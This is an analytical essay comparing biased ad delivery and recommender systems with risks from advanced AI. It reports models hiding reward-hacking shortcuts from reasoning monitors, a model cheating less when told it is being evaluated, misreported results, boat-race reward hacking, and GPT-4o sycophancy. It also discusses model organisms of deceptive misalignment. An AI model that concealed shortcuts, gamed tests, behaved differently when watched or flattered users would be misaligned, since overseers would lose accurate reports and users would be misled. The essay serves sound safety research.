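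The court's orders bound Meta only until 27 June 2026. Unless the parties agreed to change that date, the settlement no longer requires Meta to meet the targets or report on them, although US housing law still applies. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide for lawyers based on the work of Imana and colleagues, described the system in June 2025 as applying to every advertisement declared as housing, employment or credit. It is not publicly known whether Meta has kept the system running since the orders expired.

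## What goal-directed systems do that recommender systems do not

Meta's correction system changed who saw housing advertisements by adjusting bids, and nothing in the delivery software worked against it. People who worry about advanced AI imagine a system that would notice such a correction and find a way around it. They call that system goal-directed, unlike Facebook's software, but the term covers several abilities, and software can have some without the others.

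### Four separable properties

As defined so far, a goal-directed system forms and revises plans towards an outcome, including in situations outside its training. This definition combines planning over many steps with acting well in new situations. Planning over many steps means choosing an action now for what it makes possible later, even if it sets the system back in the meantime. Acting well in new situations means reaching the outcome by a route that training never rewarded.

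Arguments about dangerous AI usually include two more properties. The system has a model of its own situation and its overseers, including who can retrain it or switch it off and when they are watching. It also acts to preserve its goal when people try to change that goal.

Planning does not imply knowledge of one's overseers, nor does such knowledge imply resistance to them. A car's satellite navigation plans a route of many turns and replans when the driver misses an exit, even in a town where nobody has used it before. But it has no information about the engineers who could update it, and it drops the old destination as soon as the driver enters a new one. An office worker may know exactly who can dismiss them and still accept new instructions without complaint.

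Hypothesis G, that advanced systems will acquire goals of their own and protect them, depends most on goal preservation. In practice it also depends on the other properties, because a system with no information about its overseers could thwart them only by luck.

### Checking the delivery software

Facebook's ad delivery does very little planning. It runs each auction for one person and one slot, and nothing in the published formula sacrifices a click now to get more later. The closest thing to planning in Meta's advertising is the Variance Reduction System, which Meta built to reduce discrimination. It keeps adjusting its bids during a campaign to balance the audience, so it is somewhat more goal-directed than the delivery system that discriminated, though it mostly reacts to imbalances rather than planning ahead.

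The software can handle some new inputs. The nearly transparent pictures that Ali and colleagues uploaded were new to it, and it still sent them to different audiences. It handles a new advertisement by predicting clicks. But if clicks were scarce, the software that the auditors tested could not rewrite the advertisement or email the user, because it could vary only the bid.

Auditors relied on the ad delivery software having no model of its overseers. Global Witness, Ali and colleagues, and Imana and colleagues all placed test advertisements and assumed that the software would deliver them like any others. If it could recognise an audit and deliver ads more evenly while one was running, a balanced result would not show that ordinary delivery was balanced. Nobody has reported any sign that the software does this.

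After Meta removed sensitive data from its models for job and credit advertisements, a large racial skew remained. Meta had not changed the objective, so the same calculation on the remaining data gave nearly the same answer. The result looks like goal preservation, but it can be explained without supposing that the software sought a way round the restriction.

Testing for goal preservation requires changing the objective and seeing whether the system keeps working towards the old one. Something close to this happened under the housing settlement, when Meta added a reward for balance and the racial skew shrank as the settlement required.

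### Shah and Vendrov on planning

Ad delivery is an easy case because its objective concerns the immediate response to an advertisement. Engineers can also use reinforcement learning to reward a recommender for long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a growing trend and names YouTube and Meta among the companies doing it.

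Ivan Vendrov, a co-author of the 2021 paper by Stray and colleagues, argued in an essay with Jeremy Nixon, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, that aligning recommenders would also help to align artificial general intelligence. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was unconvinced, partly because he doubted the evidence that recommenders do much harm. His more basic objection was that alignment concerns systems that act deliberately and make plans in situations their designers have not seen. Recommenders do not do this, so he expected few lessons to carry over.

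Vendrov agreed that this was the crux, though he was unsure what Shah meant by "deliberately". He replied that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, a small but growing share of recommenders, are "definitely capable of generating and executing complex novel sequences of actions". They also constantly encounter new situations because the world around them keeps changing, unlike the toy environments in much alignment research.

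Shah asked how Vendrov knew that. Shah thought it better to model most reinforcement learning systems as repeating what had worked well in the past. The only exceptions he could suggest were some of the largest systems: AlphaZero, which plays chess and Go, and OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play video games.

Producing novel sequences is weak evidence of planning. A site can choose and order ten posts from a thousand in nearly 10³⁰ ways, so almost every feed is a sequence nobody has seen before, and the same would be true if the site chose posts at random. Adapting to a changing world is not much better evidence, since engineers can keep a recommender up to date by retraining it on last week's clicks.

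A more telling test would be to remove what used to work, for example by suddenly replacing a video site's feed with a search box. A system that repeats past successes would be useless until engineers retrained it, while a planner would look for ways to hold users' attention through the search box. Vendrov's reply gives no reason to think that a recommender would pass this test, and Shah's argument about planning is stronger. But a system that only repeats what worked can still behave in ways that look planned.

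### The incentive to change the user

In a hypothetical example, a user initially clicks on 50% of the cooking videos a site shows her and 40% of the celebrity gossip videos. Each gossip video she is shown raises her chance of clicking on the next one by five percentage points, up to a limit of 80%. A recommender that maximises the chance of the next click shows cooking. Over ten videos, cooking yields 5 clicks on average and gossip yields 6.2, so a recommender that maximises total clicks over all ten shows gossip. The two yield the same number of clicks over five videos, and over any longer series the objective rewards changing what she likes.

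Krueger, Maharaj and Leike showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020) that training can bring out such an incentive in software that never looks ahead. They started with a recommender that engineers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its accuracy score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict, but its designers want only the former.

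The researchers tested this first in a small game, in which a program plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating costs the program half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. A program that always cooperates therefore averages zero points a round, and one that always defects averages minus a half. The learning rule took account only of the current round, so the program should have learned to defect, and simple learners mostly did. (A standard method called Q-learning was an exception, and kept cooperating in three runs out of five.)

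They then added an outer layer of selection. Many copies of the program learned in parallel, and the researchers periodically replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperation now often spread, because copies that happened to cooperate tended to have better scores at the time of comparison and so multiplied. The population could therefore behave as if it were investing in the future, even though each copy still learned only from the current round and didn't need to represent the future.

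Krueger and colleagues repeated the exercise on a simulated news site. Showing readers a story increased their interest in its topic, and how often they used the site depended on how much they liked the top story. The extra selection made the recommender more accurate and made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The effect appeared only in recommenders that were over 60% accurate, so testing weaker ones would not have revealed it.

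One remedy was to move the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none of them benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but failed on the news site.

Krueger and colleagues designed their simulation so that a recommender could change its readers, so the result is not evidence that real news sites change theirs. It does show that changing only the training method can produce a system that pursues the same objective by different means. Auditors who examine one version of a recommender may therefore learn little about even the next version.

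Carroll and colleagues studied recommenders that optimise directly for the long run. They cite Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), among others, for the argument that such systems have an incentive to manipulate users. In their simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. Measured against how preferences would have drifted under random recommendations, it did 35% worse than a short-sighted recommender, which optimises only for the present. The short-sighted one did 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. So even a short-sighted system can change people's tastes a good deal, which means that such a change is not in itself a sign of planning.

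A system's influence on the outcomes it predicts is not always harmful. A good collision alarm makes its own predictions false because drivers brake, which prevents crashes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against trying to prevent all preference change, since users often consent to it, and proposes that recommenders learn which preferences people would like to have. Someone who asks a music service to broaden their taste has consented in this sense, but the woman in the example who ends up watching gossip probably has not.

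In 2022, it was unclear how much of this happened outside simulations. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) predicted that strategies exploiting preference change were "bound to arise" as companies pursued long-term engagement. But Carroll and colleagues wrote that year that nobody had yet measured the extent of undesirable influence in practice.

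The 2026 field experiment by Stray, Baker and colleagues showed that rankings can shift political attitudes slightly when researchers set out to shift them. It did not test whether software that maximises engagement learns to cause such shifts by itself.

A recommender trained for long-term engagement is a mixed case on the four properties. It gives up clicks now for more clicks later, as a planner would, but probably by repeating what worked before. Its data describe users in detail but include nothing about the engineers who can retrain it. It does not defend its objective against those engineers, but it could weaken user complaints as a means of correction, because users who come to like what it shows them have less reason to complain. Krueger and colleagues point out that the same problem can arise wherever developers train a system on human feedback, because changing people's preferences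 can make them easier to satisfy.

*Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* describes a related, more recent case in which a language model sometimes reasoned, during reinforcement learning, about how its actions might shape the behaviour of future models. It sometimes avoided behaviour that training could reinforce and sometimes proceeded anyway. It also sometimes produced requests for its developers to exclude an output from training or give it a negative reward. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the influence of present actions on future scores worked through blind selection. OpenAI's model described a similar influence in its reasoning, which requires some representation of its own training. That does not amount to goal preservation, because a request for a negative reward might help the developers correct the model as easily as it might steer them.

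### What happens after a correction

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can read an account of the behaviour as well as observe it. A correction can change that account without changing the behaviour. Facebook's delivery software cannot produce such an account. When Meta adjusted the bids, the audience changed, and anyone who counted the viewers could see by how much.

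Google found an example by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of earning a high score without doing the task as intended. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

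If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it mentioned fell from about 89 to 80, and the number it did not mention rose from 11 to 46. A developer who monitored only the words used in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less. Google cites the episode to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

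The penalty gave reasoning that mentioned a shortcut a lower score than reasoning that left it out, so training would favour leaving it out whether or not the model aimed to hide anything. The same kind of blind selection spread cooperation in the small game. The figures therefore do not establish that the model hid its shortcuts in order to keep taking them, which would be goal preservation. The finding is weak evidence for G, but it does show that developers can unintentionally train a model to conceal what it does, which makes their usual way of observing its behaviour less reliable.

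There is more direct evidence that some models respond to being watched. In November 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts. When the researcher added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% before and 53% after).

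The work took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and its author calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have read the extra line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, in which case it was simply obeying. Either way, the model changed its behavior in response to information about its evaluators. Facebook's software could not have done this, and audits of it would have been much less useful if it could.

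*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. In peralice's wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, roughly a third as often as the next best model. Some of that improvement is probably real, but Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions sometimes gave different numbers from those in its code, and the researcher at first took these cases for grader errors.

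Other results count against the more alarming predictions. Google reports that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving outside the laboratory by mid-October 2026. Whatever these findings mean for G, they bear on it in a way that no audit of job advertisements could, because they come from systems that can describe their own work and respond to information about how people are testing them.

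### Claims the advertising cases cannot support

Skewed advertisements are not evidence that advanced AI will deceive its developers, behave better when it recognises a test, resist retraining or seek power to protect a goal, because ad delivery systems do none of these things. Better documentation of the skew would not change that. Shah's objection is correct when someone cites the mechanic advertisement to support any of these claims.

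Recommenders trained for long-term engagement can provide a little more evidence about misalignment, because they help test whether rewarding a system for long-term results leads it to influence people in ways nobody asked for. But much of this evidence comes from simulations, and it concerns what training selects for rather than what a system would do to defend itself.

Shah's objection does not defeat hypothesis S, the narrower claim about incomplete objectives, because S requires optimising power but not planning. An auction that optimises only for the next free slot can supply that power. Krueger and colleagues also treat the behaviour in their experiments as a specification problem, describing performance metrics as "incomplete specifications", even though none of their learners needed to plan.

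Google's training run also fits S, and it involved a much more capable kind of system. The penalty covered shortcuts that the model mentioned but missed many that it did not mention, and those became more common. Similarly, Meta met its target for balanced audiences while the number of people who saw the advertisements, which the target did not cover, fell. The two cases are similar whether or not the language model had goals of its own.

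Recommender systems lack these properties, which limits how well the advertising record can indicate the size of the problem in advanced AI. The delivery software could raise its score only by choosing who saw an advertisement. A system that plans in new situations has many more ways to raise its score, so it is likely to conflict with more of the values that its objective omits.

The part of S about warnings also changes. Outsiders found Facebook's skew with ordinary accounts and small budgets, and nothing in the software prevented Meta from acting on their findings, so Meta was responsible for the years of delay. In Google's run, the most convenient warning sign weakened as the behaviour became more common. Facebook's case shows how slowly a company may respond to an obvious failure, and developers of more capable systems may have to respond to failures that are much harder to notice.

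## Whether greater capability cures or worsens the failure

Facebook's delivery software skewed its audiences because a user's sex helped predict clicks, and the software had no information about why anyone might object to the skew. A more capable system could be worse, because it would find correlations that today's software misses. It could also be better, because it might recognise that a lopsided audience for a job advertisement is unfair and avoid producing one. How well the advertising case supports conclusions about advanced AI depends on which effect is stronger.

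Researchers have long disagreed about how likely misalignment is to cause serious harm. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory* describes an informal 2021 survey in which some AI safety researchers put the chance of serious risks from misalignment below 5% and others put it above 95%.

### Dung's test

The philosopher Leonard Dung argued in 2023 that existing failures give us reason to expect worse ones from advanced AI. He calls a system misaligned when its goals differ from those its designers want it to have. He counts a system as having a goal whenever attributing that goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does, so even software that never plans ahead can have goals.

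On Dung's account, before calling a system misaligned, one has to rule out that it lacked the ability to do better. A chess program that keeps losing may have the right goal but play badly.

He applies this test to two cases. One is ChatGPT as it was in January 2023, which confidently stated falsehoods, such as that 47 was larger than 64, and would make racist remarks if a user asked it to pretend. The other is a program that OpenAI trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the developers assumed that a program rewarded for points would also try to win the race. Instead, it found a place where it could go in circles, repeatedly crashing into a wall and another boat, and score more than it could by racing properly.

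Dung gives three reasons to think that these systems could have done better. First, the tasks the designers intended were no harder than what the systems did, since finishing a race is easier than discovering that loop. Second, less capable systems sometimes behave better. A poor player, for example, would never have found the loop. Third, small changes to a prompt, such as adding a request to think step by step, can improve a language model's answers, which suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge.

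On the first two counts, lack of ability does not explain skewed ad delivery either. Even a program that picked eligible users at random would reach a nearly balanced audience. Ali and colleagues' comparison of advertisements with and without pictures suggests that cruder software would also have produced less skew. The point about prompts does not apply, because nobody gives this software written instructions.

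However, Dung's definition also requires that the designers did not want the result, and Meta may have been content with the clicks. Dung mentions recommender systems only in a note, as another possible example, and concedes that their designers may have had worse intentions than the example assumes.

### Five features, and one that does not fit

From ChatGPT and the boat race, Dung concludes that misalignment tends to have five features:

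1. It is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect.
2. It is hard to remedy.
3. It does not depend on a particular method of training.
4. It makes a system less useful.
5. It is the default result of machine learning, and developers can often prevent it only after long trial and error, if at all.

The job advertisements fit some features on this list better than others. Their skew was hard to predict from the code but easy to detect by counting viewers, and Meta greatly reduced it in housing advertisements once a court required it to. The fourth feature, loss of usefulness, fits worst. A chatbot that makes things up is a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to improve it, whereas a skewed audience can bring in more clicks. Dung finds some hope in that loss because it gives companies less reason to deploy a badly misaligned system, but this doesn't apply to failures that make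 money.

Dung expects misalignment to become harder to detect as systems improve, because people will struggle to check the work of a system that is better at science than they are. He also expects more reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers intended, as the boat-racing program did. He describes another danger, specific to advanced AI, that a system might understand its own training and behave well until nobody can stop it. That prediction is part of hypothesis G, the claim about systems that protect their own goals, and neither ChatGPT in 2023 nor the boat-racing program provides much evidence for it.

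His claim about prejudice is closer to the advertising cases. A capable language model may learn that answers to certain questions in its training text tend to allude to subtle racist stereotypes, a pattern that a weaker model would miss. Training to predict text rewards the model for reproducing this pattern, so the more capable model may give the more racist answer.

Better click prediction works in a similar way, because it lets the software use fainter correlations between people's behaviour and their sex. But it can also help some people whom cruder software misses. If women seldom click on mechanic advertisements, a program that predicts clicks from sex alone will show the advertisements to almost no women, while a better one could pick out the women who want the job. Those women would benefit even if the audience remained mostly male.

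Dung also accepts that capability can make alignment training more effective. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters would have marked down many of its false or offensive answers had those answers come up in training, so part of the problem was that the model generalised poorly from the ratings it did receive. A more capable model might generalise better. The concession is sensible, but it weakens his test. If more capability would have prevented some of ChatGPT's failures, lack of capability was part of their cause, and Dung acknowledges that misalignment and lack of capability cannot always be cleanly separated.

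### Knowing a value and acting on it

A click predictor has no representation of fairness, whereas a modern language model can explain why a skewed job advertisement is wrong, describe the law on indirect discrimination and suggest a remedy. If Facebook's software discriminated because it had no information about equal access, then systems that have learned about equal access from human writing may not do the same.

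The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a more general reason for optimism in a series of essays on how far present evidence applies to future AI. He expects a neural network that performs well on varied training data to behave fairly sensibly in new situations, because it will settle on one of a small range of natural interpretations of its task. He thinks that doing what people actually want is one of these interpretations, and that it would take little extra information to single it out.

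Steinhardt's view is much more hopeful than Marklund and colleagues' estimate of how much information a safe objective needs, mainly because he expects a network to extrapolate from one case to the next. A model that has read a great deal about sex discrimination in hiring does not need separate training on hiring for mechanic jobs.

But a system can represent a value without acting on it. A model trained to predict text learns what both a fair-minded employer and a bigoted one would write, and the rest of its training determines which of them its decisions resemble. Human ratings may not be enough to make it resemble the fair-minded one, because an answer that fools the rater can score as well as one that does what the rater wants. Steinhardt accepts this and hopes that tools for examining a model's internals will supply the information that ratings miss.

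*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bai and colleagues that models which pass explicit tests for prejudice still show stereotypes when they compare two candidates. Researchers can examine this gap in more detail with hiring experiments, because these give a language model the kind of selection task that recommender systems perform.

### Language models that screen job applicants

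In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview candidates who had the same qualifications but whose names suggested that they were Black or white, and male or female. Every request contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of the law to a detailed account of fair hiring.

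In a simple version of the task, the instructions worked and the groups fared almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture, or an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates. In one model, Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. Some of the company descriptions came from Meta's careers page, which praises diversity, but deleting that praise made little difference.

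The employer's instructions stated the value outright, so ignorance of it is a poor explanation for the failure. Asking three leading models to reason in writing before they answered removed the racial gap in one setting, but the gap returned when they could accept only the top 10% of candidates. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and found no mention of either in its written reasoning.

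Changing the model's internal activity worked better. Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find the patterns of activity that distinguished Black from white candidates and men from women, then shifted those patterns to the midpoint between the groups whenever the model ran. In the four open models they treated this way, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The method worked even when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college alumni network.

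This is encouraging for Steinhardt's hope of repairing models from the inside. But the repair worked by stopping the model from using what it had inferred about race and sex, not by improving its grasp of fairness. Deleting sensitive data had not prevented such use at Meta.

The direction of these gaps is surprising if one expects language models to copy past discrimination. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, looked at how the direction had changed over time. They tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real American job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in name, and the model had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. Five of the results show the pattern:

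| Model | Released | Lead of white names over Black names, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

In an earlier large field experiment, human recruiters at American companies favoured white names by 1.6 points, slightly less than GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points. No later model significantly favoured white or male candidates. Some favoured women, and Claude 3 Haiku did so the most, by 5.8 points.

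This is the best evidence that the failure shrinks as models improve, but other things changed along with capability. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training against bias first pushed the models past neutrality and later brought them closer to it. Their panel contains only one model from 2023, and they used a single prompt with hidden reasoning switched off. The prompt also lacked the descriptions of company culture that helped produce the gaps Karvonen and Marks found, so a model that looks neutral here might not be neutral in use.

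An average gap of zero can also hide unequal treatment of individuals. In every model released since 2024, changing the name changed the decision in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. Where the overall gap was close to zero, the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of a name.

Keita and colleagues found a bias towards men in a different task. They gave five models, most of them old or small, 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that suggested different sexes and ethnic groups. The models estimated a salary for each candidate and recommended ten jobs. On average, every model estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The job recommendations, the output closest to what a recommender system produces, differed less, with men's lists tilted slightly towards management.

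The male and female versions also differed in wording, such as "decisive" for a man and "empathetic" for a woman. Keita and colleagues separated the effect of wording from that of explicit gender markers in a further test with 300 résumés and four models. A male name, title and pronouns alone raised the estimate in three of the four models when they played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they played a senior expert with training in fairness. The masculine wording raised the estimate in every case.

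Whether recent models appear to favour women or men may depend on whether researchers test interview decisions or salaries. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of hiring in Japan, reports that David Rozado found a preference for women in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions, but suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the task is framed.

Together, the experiments show that a model can make decisions that violate a value stated in its instructions. They are weaker evidence for hypothesis S, the claim about incomplete objectives, because nobody has established which part of the training produced these violations. None of the three main experiments tested the most capable models of late 2026.

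### What user ratings did to GPT-4o

The cause is clearer in a case where a language model got the kind of feedback that recommenders get. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

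OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account. During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several measures and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together weakened the main measure that had limited flattery.

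OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, already had a rule against flattery, and GPT-4o could presumably have explained what is wrong with flattering people. GPT-4o still became more flattering, because its training rewarded answers that users liked.

The checks before release failed for a related reason. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their ratings, their preferences between answers and their use of the product. The update did well on those measures, as one would expect of a model trained partly on user ratings. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the users' response. Its release checks included no specific test for flattery, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

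This is better evidence than the job advertisements that values are hard to specify, because OpenAI had publicly committed to the value and had a reason to protect it. Indifference still explains part of the failure, since the company knew about the risk and could have built a test for it. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and the next day began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It acted quickly because it had a better version available and the flattery was harming its product. Meta, whose skewed housing advertisements did not obviously harm its business, took years to act.

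### What carries over to stronger systems

In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different* (2022), Steinhardt warns against extending trends from current systems to future ones, arguing that increases in scale often produce new kinds of behaviour. One of his examples is a network that had learned its training problems perfectly after 1,000 steps but failed almost completely on new ones. Its performance on new problems suddenly improved after about 100,000 steps and was nearly perfect by a million, so anyone who judged the network by its early results would have been wrong about what it could learn.

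The hiring audits illustrate the same danger. A forecaster in 2023 with evidence only from GPT-3.5 could reasonably, but wrongly, have predicted that later models would favour white men.

Yet Steinhardt also thinks that empirical findings often carry over surprisingly far if researchers identify the right generalisation. Researchers discovered in 2013 that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it, and he knew of no later network that was immune. Biologists' discoveries about viruses that infect bacteria also applied to far more complex organisms. For hiring, the general finding that a name can wrongly change a decision carried over from older models to newer ones, although the direction of the bias did not.

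*Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023) offers a way to choose between generalisations. Steinhardt proposes that an ability that would improve a model's performance in training will probably appear eventually, even if current models show little sign of it. He also expects complex strategies to replace simple ones as models grow. Flattery was already an example when he wrote, two years before the GPT-4o update. Perez and colleagues had found that larger models tended to repeat the views of the person they were talking to, and gave less accurate answers to people who seemed less educated.

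If the first principle holds, greater capability should not remove a skew in ad delivery that comes from accurate prediction, because using the correlation improves the score. More capable language models trained on human ratings should give fewer openly prejudiced answers, since raters mark them down. The principle gives no reason to expect a similar decline in biases that raters cannot see in any single answer, and flattery should increase for as long as people reward it.

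Behaviour that costs a model points only when someone notices it is harder to forecast. Steinhardt gives an example in which raters score answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer gets 6, a deceptive one gets 6.5 if the rater is fooled and 1 if not. By deception he means misleading the rater in a way that earns at least as high a score as doing the task, whether or not the model intends it. If *p* is the chance of fooling the rater, deception pays when

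6.5 × *p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) > 6

which means that *p* must be above about 91%. A model that could fool raters 90% of the time would score best by always being honest, and one that could do so 92% of the time would score best by always deceiving them. Steinhardt expects the real change to be more gradual, because some questions make deception easier than others. Even so, a series of models that became more honest as they improved would be weak evidence that the next one would be honest too.

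## Whether recommender systems can serve as model organisms

Some researchers deliberately produce dangerous behaviour in models they control so they can study it, rather than waiting for it to appear by itself. They call these models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biology.

Biologists use the term "model organism" for species that they study partly to learn about others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces the term's spread to the genome-sequencing projects of the 1990s. In 2000, the US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list that included the mouse, the fruit fly and the zebrafish.

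Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* that AI safety needed the same kind of research. They saw almost no strong evidence for the failures that worried them most, in which a system deceives the people who train or operate it. For example, a model might behave well in training so that its developers release it, then pursue a different goal. Without even a toy case to examine, researchers were relying largely on philosophical argument to choose what to work on.

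Recommender systems already exist and already fail, so they might seem to offer a supply of model organisms that nobody has to build.

### Four requirements

In the 2024 AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger compares his method to infecting a mouse with a disease and then trying treatments. He accepts that results in mice often don't carry over to people.

The comparison suggests what a good model organism needs. The mouse's disease has to work like the human one, at least at the stage that the treatment targets. Researchers have to be able to cause and cure it, or they cannot tell what produces it. They need to look inside the animal to see what changed, and they need plenty of similar mice, because a single animal may recover by chance. For an AI system, the equivalent requirements are that:

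1. the failure shares a mechanism with the one that researchers fear;
2. they can produce and remove it at will;
3. they can observe it inside the system;
4. they can repeat the experiment cheaply.

Biologists weigh other considerations when they choose a species, and the encyclopedia lists twenty, including ethics and funding. The four above matter most here because they determine what an experiment can establish.

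### Facebook's software as an experimental animal

Facebook's ad delivery meets the first requirement for hypothesis S, the claim that strongly optimising an incomplete objective damages whatever the objective omits. It doesn't meet that requirement for hypothesis G, because the software has no goals that it protects.

Outsiders have only partial control over a recommender system. They can change an advertisement's picture, text or budget and compare the audiences of paired advertisements. Since 2023 they have also been able, in effect, to switch on Meta's correction by declaring an advertisement as housing. But S is a claim about objectives, and outsiders cannot change the software's objective. They cannot retrain the software with equal access included in its objective, or without data on users' sex, to see whether the skew disappears.

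The software fails the third requirement because outsiders can see the totals for an audience but not the predictions and bids that produced them. They also can't see the classifier that processed Ali and colleagues' nearly transparent pictures.

An audit like the one Imana and colleagues ran is cheap to repeat, since their 36 pairs of advertisements would have cost at most $1,440 at $20 per advertisement. But no one can repeat it exactly, because rival advertisers bid differently each day and Meta can change its software without notice. Biologists dealt with a similar problem by breeding animals to be alike, and the Wistar Institute was standardising rats as early as 1906. Nobody outside Meta can keep a copy of the 2019 delivery software and run it again. If a later audit finds less skew, the cause could be a new model, a new policy or a change in what other advertisers pay.

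Most of these limits come from a lack of access. Meta can retrain its own models, inspect their predictions and test changes on past data, so the same software could be a reasonable model organism for Meta's engineers.

Facebook's software does have one advantage over most laboratory models, because its failure appeared without researchers inducing it. Hubinger and colleagues rank demonstrations by how much researchers do to produce the failure. In the least realistic, they train or instruct a model to misbehave, which shows only that it can. In increasingly realistic demonstrations, the failure appears under conditions chosen to favour it, in ordinary training, or in training designed to prevent it. The skew in Facebook's job advertisements appeared in an ordinary commercial product. Some of it remained after Meta extended its correction to jobs, and this remaining skew would belong in the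 last category if Meta was really trying to remove it.

### What simulations can and cannot test

Carvalho argues for experimenting on simulated recommenders because trying out new objectives on a deployed system is expensive, puts many users at risk and is arguably unethical. In his toy society of cooperators and cheats, he could try any rule for suggesting new neighbours, including deliberately bad ones.

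One of these rules, which Carvalho labelled "fair", introduced cooperators to cooperators and cheats to cheats. To his surprise, cooperation spread more slowly under this rule than under random introductions. He suspects that the rule separated the two groups, so cheats had fewer cooperators to imitate, but he did not test this explanation. He also made recommenders compete, an experiment that no outside researcher could run on Facebook. Competition generally left the society better off than either engagement maximisers or no recommender.

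A simulation easily meets the requirements for control, observation and cost. Whether it shares a mechanism with the real case depends on what the programmer assumed about people. Carvalho's cheats change their behaviour by copying more successful neighbours, and if real users don't do that, the result about the "fair" rule may not apply to them. A simulation can therefore show what follows from a set of assumptions, sometimes including consequences nobody expected, but researchers still have to check those assumptions against real users.

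### Language models with induced faults

A language model gives researchers much of the same control without requiring them to invent the system's behaviour. The best-known examples concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues first found this after training a model to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. Turner and colleagues later reproduced the effect in minimal versions that are easier to study. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested medical, financial and sports versions and found that between 27% and 35% of answers to questions outside the training topic were misaligned.

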